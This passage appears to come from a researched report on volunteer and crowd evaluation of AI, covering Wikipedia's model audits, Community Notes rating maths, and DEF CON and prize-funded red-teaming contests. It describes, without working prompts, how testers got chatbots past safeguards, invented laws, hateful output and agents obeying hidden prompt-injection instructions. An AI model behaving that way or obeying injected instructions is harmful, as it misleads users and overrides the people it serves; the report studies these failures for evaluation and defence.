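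### Mandatory reporting beside volunteer collection

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require companies to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious or safety-critical ones. In June 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced H.R. 9333, a bill that would define types of incident and prepare for federal reporting.

The case for going further is that companies have information volunteers can't find in news reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses for incident data that include discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurance. A single news story may reveal a new risk, but an insurer needs to know how many people used the system without trouble, and usually only the company that runs it has that information.

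Volunteers would still be needed if reporting became mandatory. Of the 148 incidents the database added from May to July, 27 were filed under AI-enabled scams and 25 under political influence operations. Scammers will not report their own scams, and the developer whose model they used may never find out. Many other cases would fall below the legal threshold for a serious incident. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* favours combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public.

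Two separate collections would also provide a check on each other. If the database contains a serious incident that the company never reported, the regulator can ask why. The overlap could also give a rough estimate of how many incidents both have missed, through a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose companies report 100 serious incidents in a year, the volunteers find 60, and 30 appear on both lists. The volunteers have then found 30% of the incidents that companies reported. If they found the same share of all serious incidents, the total would be 200, of which 70 are on neither list. The true total would probably be higher, because a newspaper story makes a company more likely to file a report, which increases the overlap. The method also requires both collections to use the same definition of a serious incident, which they currently do not.

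All of this depends on regulators publishing at least a short summary of each official report, with dangerous details delayed and victims' names removed. Companies will object that this helps people sue them. Lawmakers could respond by barring the report itself as evidence in court, while still letting victims obtain the underlying logs and emails. Companies would then have less reason to write evasive reports, and the families in a case like the Dutch one could still prove what happened to them.

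## How volunteers test AI tools and combine their verdicts

Wikipedia's editors were testing AI long before ChatGPT, because patrollers relied on models to pick out edits to check. A model that scored edits badly wasted their time and led them to revert good work, so editors had a reason to record its mistakes. Several times, they got a model changed or a bot switched off.

### ORES and the Italian "ha"

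The Wikimedia Foundation built ORES to score edits for anyone who asked. A program could send it an edit's ID number and get back, usually in about a second, the estimated probability that the edit was damaging. Other models estimated whether the editor had acted in good faith or how good an article was. By 2020 the service had 110 models for 44 languages (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020, *ORES*). ORES only supplied scores, and the volunteers who wrote patrolling tools and bots decided how to use them.

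After Italian Wikipedia got its model, an editor called Rotpunkt set up a page where patrollers could list its mistakes. Within hours they had grouped the wrongly flagged edits under headings, including "corrections to the verb for have". "Ha" means "has" in Italian, but the developers had put it on a list of informal words because English-speaking vandals type it as laughter. The developers removed "ha" from the Italian list, kept "hahaha", and released a clearly better model.

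Basque editors noticed after a year that their article quality model gave too much weight to category links, so the developers removed those links from the model. The new model did slightly worse on the formal accuracy statistics, but editors said it matched their own idea of quality better. Their opinion matters because the model was supposed to reproduce their idea of quality, although they may have been inclined to like a change they had asked for.

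Editors also complained that ORES was biased against people who edit without an account. To check, the developers rescored the same edits as if unregistered people or newcomers had made them. One type of model then flagged nearly every edit as damaging, while another could still tell good edits from bad ones. Because the edits hadn't changed, the first result was strong evidence of bias, and the developers fixed the problem.

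On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer wrote PatruBOT, a bot that reverted any edit that ORES scored above a certain threshold. The threshold was far too low, and confused editors asked the developers why ORES had rated their edits poorly. The Spanish editors listed the bot's errors on wiki pages, agreed that it was making too many, and had an administrator block its account. A later bot used a higher threshold and was still running in 2020.

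Halfaker led the development of ORES, and he and Geiger chose these cases, so they show what editors' audits can achieve but not how often complaints led to no change. *ORES-Inspect*, which describes a tool for auditing the models, lists three obstacles: finding enough relevant errors, working out whether they form a pattern, and persuading the designers to fix it. The Italian editors overcame the third because the developers had asked for their complaints. The Spanish editors didn't have to persuade anyone outside their community, since any administrator could block the bot. People who find faults in a company's chatbot usually haven't been asked for complaints and can't block the chatbot.

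### What replaced ORES

In 2023 the Foundation began moving its models to Lift Wing, a newer hosting system. It planned to connect ORES's old web address to Lift Wing that September so that existing tools would mostly keep working. The Foundation moved the old models too, but stopped developing them and focused on Revert Risk, a model that predicts whether editors will revert an edit.

One version of Revert Risk works in any language, whereas the older method needed a separate model for each wiki and had reached only about 33 of roughly 330. *WE 1.3.4 Roll out Revert Risk Filters to Wikis*, an entry in the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, Phabricator, describes a plan to bring Revert Risk to more than 150 Wikipedias that lack the older models.

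The disadvantage is that Revert Risk learns from past reverts, whereas the older models learned from edits that volunteers had labelled as damaging or not. Editors revert edits for many reasons, and vandals revert edits too. The new model therefore learns from what people did, including their mistakes, rather than from what editors think they should have done.

### Wikibench

Testing a model on past reverts has the same weakness as training it on them. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) instead lets editors build their own test. It adds a small form to the page where a patroller is already looking at an edit. The patroller marks the edit as damaging or not and the editor's intention as good or bad, and can add a note or say that they aren't sure.

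Each labelled edit gets its own wiki page, which lists everyone's individual labels and one "primary" label meant to represent the community's view. The primary label starts as the first person's choice, and the software never updates it by counting votes. Anyone can change it or change it back, and people who disagree can argue on the talk page as they would about an article.

Twelve English Wikipedia editors used the tool for a week and labelled 757 edits. The researchers asked each editor for at least ten labels and three discussions a day on five days, and offered each $150, which some declined. All twelve exceeded the minimum number of labels, half of them by more than three times.

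The discussions brought out facts that would not have come up in a vote. One participant saw no problem with an edit that added a picture of a Southeast Asian coffee product. A participant in Singapore had noted that the picture showed a company logo, which made it a copyright violation. After reading the note, the first participant agreed that the edit was damaging.

Participants also changed the rules of the exercise. After arguing over an edit that added links to an article already full of them, they rewrote the definition of "damaging" to leave out edits that make an article neither better nor worse. They excluded edits that administrators had since hidden from the public, because outsiders couldn't check them. They also attached a warning that the collection doesn't represent ordinary edits, since 61% of its edits were damaging.

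Keeping the individual labels makes it possible to distinguish two kinds of disagreement that a single agreed label would hide. If people disagree and say they are unsure, the edit is probably ambiguous. If they disagree but are all confident, they probably have different standards.

The researchers then used the primary labels to compare the old model, ORES, with the new one, Revert Risk. When given a random damaging edit and a random harmless one, ORES scored the damaging edit higher 84% of the time, and Revert Risk 79%. Revert Risk had done better in the Foundation's tests, which used past reverts. In one case Revert Risk correctly predicted that an edit would be reverted, but the edit removed vandalism and the vandal reverted it.

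Halfaker led ORES and helped write the Wikibench study, so he had a stake in this comparison, although the participants supplied the labels. The gap is probably too large to be chance, but it was measured only on edits that twelve patrollers chose from one wiki. It doesn't show that ORES was better for the hundreds of wikis that never had one of its models.

The primary labels are also a doubtful measure of a community's view. Only 57% of the edits received labels from two or more people, so the labels for roughly 325 edits each reflected one editor's opinion. Everybody could see who had given which label, and one participant worried that if the "big guys" went one way, "maybe the small guys will follow."

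To check Wikibench's labels, Kuo and colleagues compared them with earlier labels for 90 edits, each labelled by one Wikipedian working alone. The two sets differed on 33 edits. Five other editors discussed those 33 without seeing either set of labels and mostly reached the same answers as Wikibench. This suggests that several people who discuss an edit label it better than one person alone. The comparison doesn't show whether they also do better than several people who vote, because the older system didn't hold votes.

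### Strange ducks on Dutch Wikipedia

Dutch Wikipedia provides better evidence of what discussion adds. Its editors had been trying to agree on a scale of article quality since 2004. *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream* (Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the editors finally agreed on one while helping to build a model that grades articles. The community had been wary of such a model and didn't want English Wikipedia's scale, but it agreed to a trial because the grades would appear only for editors who switched them on.

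The developers began with a deliberately crude scale of five grades, in which the middle grade depended only on an article's length. They posted the model's grades for 100 articles and invited comments, and editors used the complaints to write a better scale. Three editors then graded each of 100 articles on the new scale, and they disagreed about 56.

When the developers asked why, several editors said they had strictly applied a rule that any article above the lowest grade must cite a source. Some decent older articles had recorded their sources in ways that didn't seem to count. The editors moved the requirement up a grade and accepted looser kinds of source. A majority vote would have produced a grade for most of the 56 articles and left the bad rule in place.

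An administrator, Ciell Brusse, also ran a page for "strange ducks", her name for grades that looked odd, and reviewed them with other editors every week. For each one, they decided whether the model was wrong, the guideline was wrong, or both were right and the editor had misunderstood. Brusse then took the results to the developers.

The final model graded 80.8% of articles correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing among five grades. It had only 160 training examples, so that figure is rough. More interestingly, editors settled a question they had failed to resolve for well over a decade. Concrete mistakes gave them something to argue about, though a patient organiser who spoke both Dutch and the developers' language probably helped just as much.

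### The summaries that editors stopped

The Foundation got a very different response in June 2025, when it announced a two-week trial of AI-written summaries at the top of articles on the mobile site. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*, one editor begged it not to test them "on mobile or anywhere else". Others wrote "yuck". Editors objected that AI makes mistakes, that the summaries would damage Wikipedia's reputation, and that nobody had told them enough in advance, according to heise online's *Wikipedia: Test of AI-generated article summaries stopped for the time being*. The Foundation paused the project the following week without abandoning it.

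The mobile trial had probably not started, since the Foundation spoke of pausing its launch. 404 Media describes an experiment that had already shown summaries to users, which is true of a small earlier experiment.

The editors rejected the summaries without measuring how many errors they contained. The Foundation had some evidence in favor of the summaries, because people in the small experiment had liked them and trusted them a lot. But readers' trust doesn't show that a summary is accurate, and it makes any errors more harmful. Both sides would have learned more if editors had first checked a few hundred summaries against the articles. The Dutch approach of letting people opt in might have made that possible.

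### When a majority is right

All these projects have to turn many opinions into one verdict. The simplest way is to take a vote. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when that makes sense, assuming that each person answers a yes-or-no question independently and is right with the same probability.

| Chance that one person is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
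| 70% | 78% | 92% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% |

Adding voters makes a majority verdict much more accurate if people are right more often than not, but less accurate if they are usually wrong. Most people can tell whether an edit contains an insult, so voting works well for that question. On a chemistry question where the wrong answer sounds more plausible, a majority vote of eleven members of the public will do worse than one person answering alone.

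Discussion can correct this when one member knows something and can show it to the rest, like the participant who noticed the logo. But discussion is slow and makes opinions less independent. If a respected editor speaks first and ten others defer, the eleven matching opinions reflect only one person's judgment.

Votes also fail when people's errors depend on which side they are on. Suppose 70 of 100 raters are on the left and most of them excuse a chatbot's false statement about a conservative politician. The majority will approve the answer, and recruiting more people in the same proportions won't change the result. Discussion may only entrench the two sides. Bridging addresses this by giving more weight to approval shared by people who usually disagree with each other.

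### How Community Notes bridges

The largest test of bridging is Community Notes on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, who developed the method at Twitter, described it in *Birdwatch* (2022). It approximates the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* as

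*rᵤₙ ≈ μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ*

Here *μ* is a constant for all ratings. The rater term *iᵤ* is high for people who like almost every note. The factors *fᵤ* and *fₙ* represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note term *iₙ* is the approval that the other terms don't account for. In the basic model, X shows the note to everyone if *iₙ* reaches about 0.40.

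The software infers the viewpoint factors from the ratings themselves, without being given anyone's politics, by searching for the values that best reproduce those ratings. It also penalises large values, more heavily for the note term than for the viewpoint factors. So if shared politics could explain a note's popularity, the software mostly attributes it to politics.

In a simplified example, 70 raters on the left (*fᵤ* = +1) and 30 on the right (*fᵤ* = −1) rate two notes. The example uses a *μ* of 0.15, sets every rater term to zero, and leaves out the penalties.

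| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who find it helpful | 63 of 70 (90%) | 42 of 70 (60%) |
| Right-wing raters who find it helpful | 3 of 30 (10%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Total | 66 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Viewpoint factor *fₙ* | 0.40 | 0 |
| Note term *iₙ* | 0.35 | 0.45 |

For Note A, the formula must give 0.15 + *iₙ* + *fₙ* = 0.90 on the left and 0.15 + *iₙ* − *fₙ* = 0.10 on the right. Adding the two equations gives *iₙ* = 0.35, which is below the threshold. Note B has the same approval on both sides, so its viewpoint factor is zero and its note term is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. X would show Note B but not Note A, even though more people found Note A helpful.

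In this simple case, the note term is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus the constant. The 30 people on the right count as much as the 70 on the left, so one side can't get a note passed just by having more raters. But a note doesn't need a majority on both sides. If everyone on the left and 30% of the right approved, the note term would be 0.50 and the note would pass, although the penalties in the real system make this harder.

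### Accurate notes that hardly anyone sees

The notes that are published seem to be accurate. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) had experts check 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found that about 97% were entirely accurate. The study covered only one subject, and good sources on it are easy to find, so notes about breaking news may be less accurate.

Notes also reduce sharing. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared posts that received a note with similar posts that didn't. Reposts fell by nearly half after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, so about three-quarters of the reposts must have happened before the note appeared.

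The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) examined about 1.76 million notes and found that more than 90% of them never appeared on X. Those that did appear took an average of about 14 days in 2025, down from more than 100 in 2022. A few very late notes can greatly raise this average, so the typical wait is probably much shorter.

Many of the hidden notes were rightly hidden, because they were wrong, pointless or about posts that weren't misleading. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) examined 283 misleading posts about the American election that had accurate notes, and found that X was not showing the notes on 209 of them (74%). The Center is a critic of X that X had sued, and it chose the posts, so 74% is not a general failure rate. The finding does show that bridging can suppress correct notes on the most divisive subjects.

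Other companies have copied the method anyway. Meta began testing its own version in the United States in 2025, using X's published algorithm, as it ended its American fact-checking programme. In July 2025 X started letting AI programs write notes, which human volunteers still have to rate. In February 2026 it added notes that an AI drafts and then revises based on volunteers' suggestions.

AI can write notes within minutes and cover posts that no volunteer would bother with, but each note still needs agreement between opposing raters, which AI can't supply. If the number of notes grows faster than the number of ratings, volunteers will have the same trouble as curl's maintainers, who received more good reports than they could read. An AI that learns from past ratings may also get better at writing notes that both sides like than at writing notes that are true.

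### Choosing a method for AI evaluation

Bridging suits questions about AI on which people's values differ and no specialist can settle the answer, such as whether a chatbot's summary of the abortion debate is biased. If raters who usually disagree with each other agree that the summary is slanted, the developer can't easily dismiss them as activists. Bridging also suits many judgments about whether an answer is harmful or offensive.

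A project needs chemists to judge whether a chatbot has given the right temperature for a chemical reaction. Bridging doesn't help with questions like this, because people on the left and the right can share a misconception, and a confident wrong answer may please both. A project can identify competent volunteers by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows. It should then let those who do well decide, even if they are only three out of a thousand.

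Many cases involve both a factual question and a value judgment. If a chatbot explains how to mix two cleaning products, a chemist should say whether the mixture gives off a toxic gas, and a wider group can then judge whether the chatbot should have explained it. If everyone answered both questions at once, their opinions about censorship could affect their answers about the gas.

Bridging could do damage when a harm affects only one group. Suppose a chatbot uses an insult that only members of a small religious minority recognise. They rate the answer as harmful, everyone else sees nothing wrong, and the formula treats the complaint as a difference in viewpoint. X can reasonably leave a note unpublished when people disagree about it, but an AI project that did the same would discard the report it most needed. The project should use bridging to decide which findings to announce as widely shared,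 and send the reports that divide people to a discussion that includes members of the affected group. This requires keeping every individual rating, as Wikibench does.

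## Open red teaming

The hacker convention DEF CON has twice let any attendee red-team AI models. In 2023, people scored points each time they made a chatbot misbehave. In 2024, they had to show that a model misbehaved regularly, which took far more work to prove and check.

### The 2023 contest

In August 2023, 2,244 people spent two and a half days in Las Vegas testing chatbots from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, each participant had 50 minutes on one of 156 laptops and could attempt 21 challenges, such as getting a model to get a sum wrong or invent a landmark. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for points. The top three each won a graphics card worth about $4,500.

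The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 6,384 submissions, of which graders accepted 2,702, or 42%. (The slides give 45.39%, which doesn't match these counts.) The acceptance rate doesn't measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because participants were trying to cause failures and submitted only the conversations they thought had worked.

The judges also disagreed about what counted as a failure. In one challenge, participants had to get a model to claim that some groups of people are less valuable than others. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a model that rated doctors above other professions. Some judges thought this was a harmless remark about the value of the job. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, thought it ranked people, because who gets to be a doctor isn't random.

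OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the main results. The most successful approaches were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. People often tell a chatbot about their opinions and circumstances, so they may unintentionally steer it towards the answer they want to hear. The chatbots usually matched the harmfulness of the user's messages, but they did not make hostile users more extreme.

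The data left out the developers' names, so the results did not show whose chatbot was safest. A ranking would have been unfair anyway, since some developers supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied products with extra filters. The White House had to persuade the companies to take part. Sven Cattell, founder of AI Village, which hosted the contest, told CyberScoop that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like."

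The organisers had promised a report for February 2024, but it appeared on 3 April, according to *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), almost eight months after the contest. By then, some of the models were probably out of date. The report's authors included people from Google and Cohere, two of the companies whose models it covered.

### How much a crowd can cover

If a fault appears with probability *p* in each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tries is

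*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

A fault that appears once in 100,000 tries has an 81% chance of showing up in 165,000 tries. However, the organisers' count of 165,000 messages includes the chatbots' replies, so people made only about 82,000 tries. They also divided these among eight developers' models, and a fault may affect only one of them.

| Independent tries | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 fault |
|---|---|
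| 165,000 (all messages) | 81% |
| 82,000 (people's messages only) | 56% |
| 10,300 (an eighth of people's messages) | 10% |

Even these figures are too high, because people repeat each other's ideas. If only one message in ten tried something new, the 82,000 messages would amount to about 8,200 independent tries, and the chance of the fault appearing across all the models would fall from 56% to 8%. Someone would also have to notice it.

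Failing to find a fault is weak evidence that it won't occur in use. If 82,000 independent tries never produce a certain fault, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 27,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million messages a day would make the mistake about 37 times a day.

Participants also divided their effort unevenly among the challenges. They held 2,350 conversations trying to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, but only 414 looking for harmful differences between languages and 191 looking for inconsistent treatment of minority groups. The laptops showed the challenges in random order, so participants' own choices probably explain most of the difference. The organisers had recruited people from many backgrounds, yet few of them worked on the subjects where their backgrounds would have helped most.

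Recruiting new people probably helps more than getting the same people to try harder. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examines 35 bug bounty programmes. The number of bugs grew in proportion to the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many bugs. Each researcher found only a limited number in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues' explanation is that people find the bugs that their own skills and ways of thinking reveal, then struggle to find more. They recommend recruiting newcomers over trying to keep researchers who have already done well.

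The exponent of 1.10 may exaggerate the effect of recruitment, because programmes with more bugs or better pay also attract more researchers. The limit on what each person finds is better evidence for recruiting newcomers. In the same study, discoveries fell over time roughly as 1/*t*^0.4, so a typical programme had about 40% as many in its tenth week as in its first. A volunteer project should therefore expect most of its testers to come and go, but it needs its reviewers to stay, because they get better at judging reports with practice.

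### Why one bad answer proves little

For the 2024 event, the organisers stopped awarding points for single failures and required testers to collect enough examples to show a tendency. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explains that a developer can dismiss any single example as statistically irrelevant, since nobody expects a model to be right every time.

Suppose a developer promises that its model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. The model can answer one such question in 20 without breaking the promise. At that rate, someone who asks 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one toxic answer, so a screenshot of one doesn't show that the promise is false.

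Three toxic answers out of 20 is a failure rate of 15%, three times the 5% the developer promised not to exceed. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 36%, so the developer could still be right. Thirty failures in 200 trials is also 15%, but the interval narrows to about 11% to 21%, so the promise is almost certainly false.

This assumes that the tester chose the questions fairly. Someone who asks 1,000 questions and reports only the 200 worst answers has shown very little. The same problem arises if a tester checks twenty minority groups and reports only the worst result, since one group is likely to look bad by chance.

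A single failure can be serious. If a chatbot reveals one real patient's records or gives one person working instructions for a weapon, the developer should act immediately rather than wait for more trials.

### The 200 flaw reports of 2024

In 2024 the target was OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, combined with WildGuard, a filter meant to block harmful requests and answers. Participants had to find behaviour that contradicted OLMo's model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers had deliberately filled the card with claims no model could satisfy.

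McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports in two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. Reviewers judged each report on significance (whether the problem was important), evidence (whether the data supported the claim) and consistency (whether the behaviour violated the model card). The paper is largely the reviewers' own account, because Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, and most of his co-authors worked for the organisations that supplied the reviewers.

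The event's software logged every prompt and answer, which made it difficult to hide unsuccessful attempts. Reviewers from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, checked each report quickly and read in full only those that passed. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the participant had given a single example of a known failure.

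Volunteer ombudspeople took the participants' side, discussed rejected reports with the reviewers and helped participants improve them. In *GRT2 Review*, a participant named Farley describes adding nine prompts to a report, the percentage of wrong answers, and the part of the model card those answers contradicted. Farley later got advice from a reviewer who happened to walk past. McGregor and colleagues think the event would have failed without this kind of in-person help. An online project would have to provide it another way, such as by publishing examples of good and bad reports.

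At first the reviewers paid nothing for single examples, which frustrated people who had found real failures. During the first day, the reviewers added $50 bounties for interesting single examples and kept $500 bounties for systematic flaws. Participants then began mass-producing ways around the safeguards at $50 each. At the end of the day, the reviewers stopped paying for these unless the participant could show a more general failure. According to the grand prize winner's account for CSET, they also began requiring reports in English because they had trouble grading answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean.

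One security engineer was annoyed by the refusal to pay for single examples and then by the new restriction, but he later won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus. His total of $2,350 was almost a third of all payouts. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments, which fits Benkler's case for small tasks. But every small report needed a reviewer, so the $50 bounties created more work than the panel could handle.

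### What the developer changed

The prize for best single submission went to a report on legal advice, which OLMo's model card did not mention. It showed that OLMo would confidently summarise laws that did not exist. The reviewers liked the first version but wanted 20 different prompts instead of eight, so the winner wrote 12 more. The developer then changed the card to warn that OLMo might give professional advice and could not replace a qualified professional.

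While checking reports, the reviewers also found that the organisers had connected the WildGuard filter to OLMo more weakly than intended. When WildGuard caught a harmful request, it instructed OLMo to refuse, but this didn't guarantee a refusal. Some reports therefore exposed a fault in the event's own setup. The finding was still useful because commercial chatbots also combine models and filters, and testing each part separately would miss such faults.

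McGregor and colleagues argue that the new wording makes responsible users much less likely to repeat two incidents in which lawyers filed invented court cases. This seems optimistic, because OLMo could still give legal advice and most people never read a model card. Sullivan & Cromwell submitted a filing with AI-generated errors in 2026, after years of publicity about lawyers making the same mistake.

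*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and three public red teaming events that they attended. It makes the broader criticism that the public can usually test only systems that companies have already built, and has no say in those still in development. Singh and colleagues ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". But they think these events teach people how AI fails, and they want companies to involve the public earlier.

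The OLMo event illustrates the imbalance, since people from the developer decided whether reports about its model were valid. Involving people earlier would help with decisions such as whether a chatbot should give legal advice at all, but it would not replace red teaming, because many faults appear only once people can use the system.

### The shortage of reviewers

Reviewing 200 reports at 30 minutes each takes 100 reviewer-hours. If the 2024 event ran for eight hours on each of its two days, it would have needed seven people reviewing without a break, and more once participants started resubmitting. The 2023 contest had 32 times as many submissions, but graders could judge a single failure quickly. Better evidence takes longer to check; for example, reading 200 answers at ten seconds each takes 33 minutes, before the reviewer has thought about whether the argument makes sense.

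The reviewers must also understand the subject. The 2024 panel could consult legal experts, and its job was easier because most of the participants were hackers who reported similar problems. McGregor and colleagues recommend that a developer that can't judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse. This is sensible for medical advice if the model does refuse. But if the developer only added a line to the model card and people kept asking for medical advice, the prohibition would be a bad excuse for ignoring reports. The English-only rule had a similar weakness, because it didn't stop anyone from using OLMo in Japanese.

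Software security shows what happens when finding problems gets cheaper and checking them doesn't. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for security holes in open-source software, and pays outside firms to check many of the findings. These are the totals that Anthropic (2026) published for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
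| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". About 31,600 candidate security holes had not had an outside review. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take one person nearly eight years of full-time work, and checking a real security hole often takes much longer than 30 minutes.

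*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck found only 217 vulnerabilities marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's own total of 629 patches suggests that 217 is too low. The number of duplicates in the ledger also rose from two to 1,670 between early September and early November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, argues that the longer a finding waits in the queue, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the same bug.

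Anthropic has also begun letting maintainers check findings themselves, which moves the work to people who are often volunteers. Of 34 reports that curl published, its team rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine. These results show why a maintainer might prefer to receive fewer reports, all of them already checked by somebody else. They don't disprove the outside firms' confirmation rate of 94%, because that rate covers only the findings the firms reviewed.

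A volunteer red teaming project can have testers do some of the checking. McGregor and colleagues think the most useful addition to their software would have been a way for testers to label each answer, for example as safe or unsafe. A reviewer could then check 20 of a tester's 200 labels at random, which takes about three minutes at ten seconds each. If all 20 are right, probably fewer than 14% of the tester's labels are wrong, which is good enough for deciding which reports deserve a full review. A public list of accepted reports would also help, because testers could see what others had already found.

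### Competitions for larger prizes

Prize competitions have since grown much bigger than the DEF CON events in money and number of attacks, though not in number of people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with a prize pool of $171,800. Participants attacked 22 models acting as agents that could use simulated tools to carry out tasks. The sponsors included the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some models were not yet public, so their developers could fix problems before release.

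*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later competition on the same website, which tested whether agents would follow malicious instructions hidden in material they had to read. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 464 participants, 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. Participants averaged about 585 chats each, compared with about eight conversations each at DEF CON in 2023.

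At 30 minutes per submission, one reviewer would need about 17 years of full-time work to read them all. So competitions this large almost have to set goals that software can check, such as whether an agent sent a message it was supposed to block. They can measure known dangers well, but they can't easily reward people for noticing harms that nobody listed in advance.

The later competition also made it easier to compare models than the 2023 contest had. Its website effectively chose each participant's default model at random, so the best attackers were less likely to all start with the same model. But the organisers removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and goal. Someone could change a few words in a successful attack and have it counted again, so there were fewer distinct weaknesses than the 8,648 successes counted.

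These participants were competing for money, so the results are weak evidence of what unpaid volunteers would do. The developers also helped pay for tests of their own models. Funding from a government institute makes this less worrying, but the organisers should still decide independently which goals to include and which results to publish.

### Harm to testers

Some of the 2023 challenges were to make a model excuse human rights violations or claim that some groups are worth less than others. CyberScoop describes a participant who got a model to write a song praising the Holocaust. An eleven-year-old also took part, though the success he described was getting a model to give directions to a nonexistent volcano.

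Fifty minutes of red teaming is probably harmless for most adults, but months of it may not be. Successful testers see more disturbing material than unsuccessful ones, and prizes based on the number of successes encourage them to continue when they should stop.

The burden also falls unevenly, because a project that relies on members of a minority to recognise obscure insults asks them to provoke abuse of their own community. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, which covers a test for bias by people from across Asia, warns that it may contain sensitive or offensive material, which the testers first had to draw out of the models and read.

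It is unclear how often red teaming causes lasting distress, but the precautions are easy enough that a project should take them anyway. It can let people choose their subjects and stop without losing points, hide violent text until they choose to open it, and keep children out of the most disturbing challenges. Software can also repeat an attack hundreds of times so that a person doesn't have to.

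### What people still add

In 2023 Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that "one thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale." AI systems can now try thousands of attacks, so scale is no longer much of a reason to invite a crowd. Sellitto also said that people from different backgrounds try things from different angles, which remains a better reason.

AI does best where a program can confirm the result. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* describes a tool from the company XBOW that reported 285 vulnerabilities and reached the top of HackerOne's American leaderboard. XBOW confirms its findings with ordinary software rather than a language model. Software can test whether a security hole lets an intruder in, but no simple program can check whether a history lesson is misleading.

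In 2023, Carlos Moreno, who leads an arts and culture nonprofit in Oklahoma, tested how chatbots handled the state's racial history. A new state law had made teachers nervous about discussing racial violence, and he expected students to ask chatbots instead. When he asked one about William H. Murray, an important figure in the state's early history, it praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his role in passing racist laws. Moreno thought of the question unprompted because he knew what was happening in local schools, though a current AI system could probably suggest it if asked for sensitive subjects in Oklahoma's history.

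Automated testing still tends to be less specific. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for human red teamers often drew on expertise in a particular field, while instructions for AI agents mostly targeted harm in general. This may reflect researchers' habits more than any limit of the agents. In *Organization Matters* (2025), one practitioner argued that human experts must write the first examples in a new field before automation can take over. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024), based on the work of Microsoft's red team, similarly concluded that automation covers more of the risks but that people remain crucial. This advice comes from people who do red teaming or study it, and the two older works predate today's best models.

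Red teaming projects once had an obvious need for people who spoke different languages. At DEF CON in 2023, Andreas Haupt, a German doctoral student, found that models were more likely to state false information confidently in German than in English. The organisers of a challenge in Singapore in late 2024 wanted to correct a mostly Western focus in red teaming, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024). Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. Models now write many languages well, so projects need fewer people just to translate. They still need people who know which words have recently become insults in their city, because the attacking model and the target may both miss these if they learned from similar text.

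Volunteers who attack a model with an AI tool can be independent testers if they publish what they find and the developer lets them test at all. Having people do the attacking does not make testing independent if the results belong to the developer. Volunteers who use AI tools should avoid using the tested company's own model as the attacker or the judge, since it may share the target's blind spots.

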